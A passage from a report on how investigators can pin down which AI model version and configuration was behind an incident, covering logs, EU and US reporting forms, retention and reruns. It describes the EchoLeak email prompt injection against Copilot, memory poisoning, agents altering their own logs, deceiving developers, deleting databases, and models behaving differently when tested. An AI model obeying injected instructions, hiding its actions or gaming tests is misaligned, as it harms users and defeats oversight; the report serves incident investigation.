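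Even a dated identifier is only the provider's own statement of which version is running. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider check whether the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response match those in its published safety tests. The hosting company Replicate offers a stronger guarantee by labeling each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the deployment is identical to the one tested.

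A model's retirement date can also mislead investigators, because services retire the same model at different times. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. An incident in June could therefore have involved Claude 3 Haiku even though Anthropic had already retired it.

Asking the chatbot which model it is is the least reliable method. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family, such as GPT or Claude, in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Older models were less reliable, and *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found that 7 of 27 were confused about their identity.

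The answer "I am GPT-4o" in a saved chat cannot show which version of GPT-4o wrote it, or even that GPT-4o did. Such an answer may be stronger evidence when it contradicts the label, because a provider has little reason to make a model identify itself as a competitor's. For example, the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick identified itself as Gemma 4, and its one-word answers and bills also indicated Gemma 4.

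## Developers' logs and the version details that reporting rules require

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model has changed, but only the company that ran it can look up which version and configuration produced a particular response. It can do this only if it recorded those details at the time and still has them.

### What only the company can supply

Ezell and colleagues use the possible causes of an incident to work out which records would reveal them. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training, system prompt or harness. Others lie in the situation, such as a web page containing hidden instructions or an unavailable tool. A third group, which they call cognitive errors, covers visible mistakes in the agent's actions. They stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind.

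Several of these causes can often explain the same output. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might build a second payment page because it missed the existing one. The harness may have failed to pass the relevant file to the model, or the model may have received the file and overlooked it. A more capable model could have avoided overlooking the file, but it probably couldn't have made up for not receiving it. Only a log of what the model received can show which happened.

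Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep or report four kinds of information:

- **The exact model and system version.** Investigators need it to group incidents that involve the same system, and to run that system again.
- **Runtime settings**, such as the temperature and the random seed. These also help to reproduce the output.
- **Activity logs**, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and an identifier for the model or component. They show what happened and in what order.
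- **Change logs** for each new model version, covering new training data, feedback and training methods, and any changes to the harness. They help to show whether a recent update introduced the problem.

Incident reports should always include the model version and the non-sensitive settings. Activity logs often contain private information, so a report could include a redacted copy while the company keeps the full log for investigators. The company would also keep the change logs and share them if an investigator asked.

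Together, these records would settle many of the doubtful cases from 2025 and 2026. If ChatGPT moved a message about suicide from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the identifier in the activity log would show which model had answered, regardless of what the menu displayed. The change log would show which weights and system prompt were in use then. No version number would reveal the fault that deleted Claude's reasoning after an idle hour. An investigator would have to see in the activity log that the earlier reasoning was missing from the model's input.

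Often no single company has all the records. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, Anthropic was best placed to know which weights had run, and Cursor was best placed to know how its harness had handled the model's output. The customer may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for such details, as many software companies already do when a program fails.

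### What the public advisories on EchoLeak leave out

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot's model to disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The flaw is listed in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so it and the affected product are easy to identify.

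Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public advisories that Copilot's harness had not filtered out the malicious email or blocked the harmful output, but not why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The difference matters for studying capability because a more capable model might be better at telling malicious instructions from a user's, but that ability alone would not stop it from following the malicious ones.

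To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the output and the model's reasoning. They would also need documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences and for Microsoft's patch. Without the change logs, an outsider who repeats the attack and sees it fail cannot tell whether the patch or a change to the model stopped it.

### Fields for the version in European reports

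Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The EU has two reporting duties, one for AI systems that its AI Act classifies as high-risk and one for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act has required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. The European Commission invited comments on a draft reporting form until November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). That form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has fields for the model, serial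 number, batch number, software version and firmware version. It also records the dates of the incident, its detection and the report separately, which would prevent the dating error in the bromide case.

These fields suit a physical device better than an online service. For example, if a programmer used Claude Code on 1 April 2026 after a long break, a correct report would give Opus 4.6 as the model and the program's version number as the software version. It would have no field for the lowered reasoning effort or the deleted reasoning. The provider could describe both in the free-text sections, but researchers cannot easily sort or count reports by free text.

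Under the second duty, companies report to the EU's AI Office about general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), though this is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's form for these reports follows the Code's list of required information.

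That list has nine items. It includes "the model involved in the serious incident" but not the model's version or configuration. A company could therefore arguably answer "GPT-4o", a name that covered at least seven versions. The version may still emerge in the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, because that report must include a root cause analysis with the model's outputs, the inputs and other contributing factors.

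The Code also requires a Model Report, in which the company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must update this report if further training, new tools or more computing power for generating answers materially weaken that explanation. Each update comes with a dated changelog, which could help the AI Office work out which version was in use on a given day. But the changelog would probably omit some harmful updates. For example, OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle, so it might not have thought its risk assessment needed changing.

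### American laws and proposed forms

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, New York adopted California's definition, which has four parts:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk
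3. loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.

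Few of the incidents in public databases would meet this definition. A suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT is a death, but it probably does not involve loss of control in the law's sense. Neither bromide poisoning nor a deleted home folder seems to fit any of the definition's four parts. Even detailed reports under these laws are therefore unlikely to supply the model versions missing from most chatbot records. The EU's definition is more promising because it includes any death that an AI system indirectly led to.

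CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would go further and require mandatory reports to include "technical data". Sidhu and colleagues write that this would include system cards and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. A card rarely identifies the version involved in an incident, because it describes a model around the time of its release and the developer may have updated the model several times since. CSET also proposes an independent agency that could uncover information nobody has at the time of the report, which might include the version.

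Sidhu and colleagues have drafted their own form, which requires the model's name and version. They make the deployment configuration optional and give the system's autonomy and its connections to tools as examples. An investigator could learn of a changed system prompt from the form only if the person who filled it in chose to mention the change.

| Document | Status | Model details | Configuration details |
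|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk form | Draft of September 2025 for a duty now in force | Model, software and firmware version | No separate field |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Optional way of meeting a duty in force | Model involved | Inputs and contributing factors, in the final report |
| OECD framework by Perset and colleagues | Voluntary international framework | Name and version, both optional | Context of use, autonomy, interacting systems |
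| CSET components | Proposal | Technical data, such as model cards | Context and circumstances |
| Ezell and colleagues | Proposal | Exact model and system version | Non-sensitive runtime settings, with more on request |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Proposal | Name and version, both mandatory | Optional |

The differences partly reflect disagreement about what a report is for. If it only has to alert an authority, a product name and a contact person may be enough, because investigators can ask for the rest. Researchers studying trends don't need the full story of any one incident, but they do need a few exact details about every incident, including the thousands that nobody will investigate. A mandatory version field would help them more than a long root-cause analysis of the most serious cases.

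### Agents have more parts that change

A report on an AI agent may need many version numbers. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what reports on attacks against agents should contain. Their list includes the versions of all the tools an agent could use and a record of those it did use, with the exact inputs and responses. It also includes the orchestration protocols, which govern how several agents work together, and their versions.

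Memory needs special treatment because the agent can change it. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording a version number for any external data or memory the agent relied on. If no version number exists, or the agent can write to the memory, the company should save the full contents. Suppose an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in March and the agent acts on it in October. The correct model version for October would not explain the action, and a log covering only October would not show where the instruction came from.

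With so many parts, an agent seldom stays the same for long. If it has ten components (the model, the harness and eight tools) and each changes at random about once a month, the chance that none of them changes in a week is *e*^(−10 × 7/30), or about 10%. An investigator who tests the agent a week after an incident would then have about a 90% chance of testing a different configuration, even if the model's name and weights were the same.

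The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. It does not specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or tasks delegated between agents. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. The EU has also postponed the logging rules, along with the other requirements in their chapter, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the duty to report incidents started before the duty to keep logs.

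### Logs that expire before anyone asks

Companies often delete logs before an incident becomes known. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It kept them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and longer if the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they normally stored nothing.

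Incidents often take longer than 30 days to come to light. Michael Lines, for example, sued OpenAI about 15 months after his overdose. If reporting delays for chatbots were exponential with the 170-day mean for driverless cars, this share of incidents would become public before the logs expired:

| Retention period | Share reported in time |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% |
| 6 months | 66% |
| 2 years | 99% |

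These figures are only a rough guide, because a company may learn of some incidents earlier through its own monitoring. Even so, they suggest that how long companies keep logs by default matters more than how long they keep them after learning of an incident. The EU's Code requires companies to keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but a company may have deleted the relevant log before it heard of the incident.

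Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for a limited default period and extend it when an investigation requires it. They also suggest longer retention for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, and strict rules on which customers qualify for zero-retention agreements. These rules would reduce the number of incidents without logs, but investigators would still have nothing to examine in the remaining cases.

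Version details take up far less space than conversations, so storage cost is a weak objection to keeping them. Suppose a company stored 100 bytes for every message, enough for a random message number, the time, the model version and a code for the configuration. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, this would come to 260 gigabytes a day, or about 95 terabytes a year, which would fit on five large hard drives, not counting backups.

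Such a record would contain none of the user's words. If the user's saved copy of the conversation included the message numbers, the company could look up the version years later without keeping the conversation. Rerunning the incident would also require the full input, including any memories and documents the product had added.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Full logs are a serious privacy risk, since people tell chatbots about their health, families and employers. Removing names does not always solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Rare combinations of details can identify a person even in a report without quotations, so Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using categories broad enough that each contains many reports.

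The version alone usually doesn't identify anyone, because millions of people use the same one. Exceptions include a version that a company gave only to a small test group or a configuration it made for one business customer. In those cases, a regulator could receive the exact version while the public database showed only the model's name.

Companies also have reasons to protect their system prompts, filters and training methods. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit reporting rules by causing an incident at a competitor to force it to disclose confidential details. They recommend distinguishing what a company must log from what it must disclose, with different levels of access for the public, researchers who want to reproduce the incident, and courts.

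A company could help group incidents without revealing its configuration by computing a short code from the system prompt, settings and software, much as the hosting company Replicate labels its deployments. Two incidents with the same code would have involved the same configuration, and a new code would show that something had changed, though not what. A single code computed from every detail might change so often that few incidents shared one, so separate codes for the prompt, the settings and the software would be more useful.

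Fear of punishment may be harder to overcome than technical objections. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to give as little detail as the form allows. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely both encourage learning and hold companies to account, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The EU's aviation system offers some encouragement because it combines mandatory reports with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of the people who report.

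### Reports from people who do not know the version

A mandatory version field can make the data worse if people have to guess what to enter. The form by Sidhu and colleagues lets people mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, but has no such options for the model version. A ChatGPT user who has only seen a product name might enter whatever the menu shows when they fill in the form. An "unknown" option would be better, because an analyst can allow for missing versions more easily than for wrong ones that look certain.

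Users could instead report the conversation's ID, which they can find. Ezell and colleagues note that people who send OpenAI a complaint can include this ID, which the company can use to find the logs. An incident form could have a field for the ID and leave the company to identify the version. It should also have fields for the time, the subscription plan and the app, in case the company's logs have expired.

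This division of work is normal in other industries. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States reached the aviation authority's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Staff of the authority's Air Traffic Organization supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. For AI incidents, the victim's family could file the first report, and the developer could then add the model version.

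A company's answer also needs checking, because its logs may record the model the user selected instead of the one that answered, or give a version name that leaves out the configuration. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent could alter its own logs to hide an attack. For that reason, they and Sidhu's team want records in which any later change can be detected.

### Version evidence in lawsuits

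A lawsuit can give people outside a company access to its records, and may be the only practical way for a family to get them. The public may still not see them, as with the sealed transcripts in the Raine case. The complaint in the Lines case quotes messages more than a year old, so the text of those conversations had survived.

Transcripts are not always enough to identify the version, even with the time of each message. Lines's last messages before his overdose came a day after an update. A log made at the time, with a version identifier for each answer, would show which version he was using. A record of when the update reached his account might also be enough.

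The model version a plaintiff used could affect the outcome of a lawsuit. A plaintiff who had used GPT-4o only before April 2025 could not rely solely on OpenAI's admission about that month's update, and would also need evidence about the earlier versions, such as internal tests or employees' messages from the time.

Logs also have to meet legal standards of evidence, and Pustozerova and colleagues argue that companies should prepare for this when they design an agent. A court may want to know who could have edited the log and whether the clocks on different servers agreed. On the day of a rollout, a clock that is wrong by a few minutes could lead investigators to attribute an incident to the wrong version.

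### Rerunning one incident on several versions

If a company has kept the old versions as well as the logs, investigators can recreate the situation and run it many times on each version. The UK AI Security Institute did this with several models after Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Its October 2026 paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and stated more often that they were being tested.

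Incident counts cannot provide such a comparison, even when an analyst divides them by use. The resulting rate combines two quantities:

*r* = *f* × *p*

Here *f* is how often a dangerous situation arises per unit of use, and *p* is the probability that the version fails in that situation. A router that sends dangerous messages elsewhere lowers *f*, and therefore the rate, even if *p* stays the same. A rerun fixes the situation and the number of attempts, so the share of attempts that fail directly estimates *p*.

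The AI Incident Database records 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the number of attempts by each model, these counts don't show which was more likely to misbehave. Investigators could compare two models by running the same scenario 100 times on each. If the first failed 30 times and the second 12 times, the difference would be 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.6 points, and would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

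Investigators can also change one part of the system at a time. If a task failed in Claude Code just after Anthropic introduced Opus 4.7 and the length limit together, they could rerun it on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, each with and without the limit. Comparing the results would show how much the weights and the instruction each contributed to the failure.

The choice of scenarios can bias a rerun. If two models are equally safe overall but fail in different situations, and investigators rerun only incidents that involved the first model, it will look worse because they chose situations in which it was known to fail. They can reduce this bias by including incidents that involved each model. A model may also behave better when there are signs that the situation is a test, so the lower attack rates of the newer Claude models may not carry over fully to real use. A rerun measures only *p*, so estimating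 how many people a version harms also requires knowing how often the situation arises.

All this depends on access to the old model and its environment, including the tools and web pages as they were at the time. Ezell and colleagues propose that when an incident is severe enough, developers let investigators work on their premises or through a special secure API. They cite as a precedent the British and American AI safety institutes, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, such access would require OpenAI to have kept the weights of a version it withdrew within five days.
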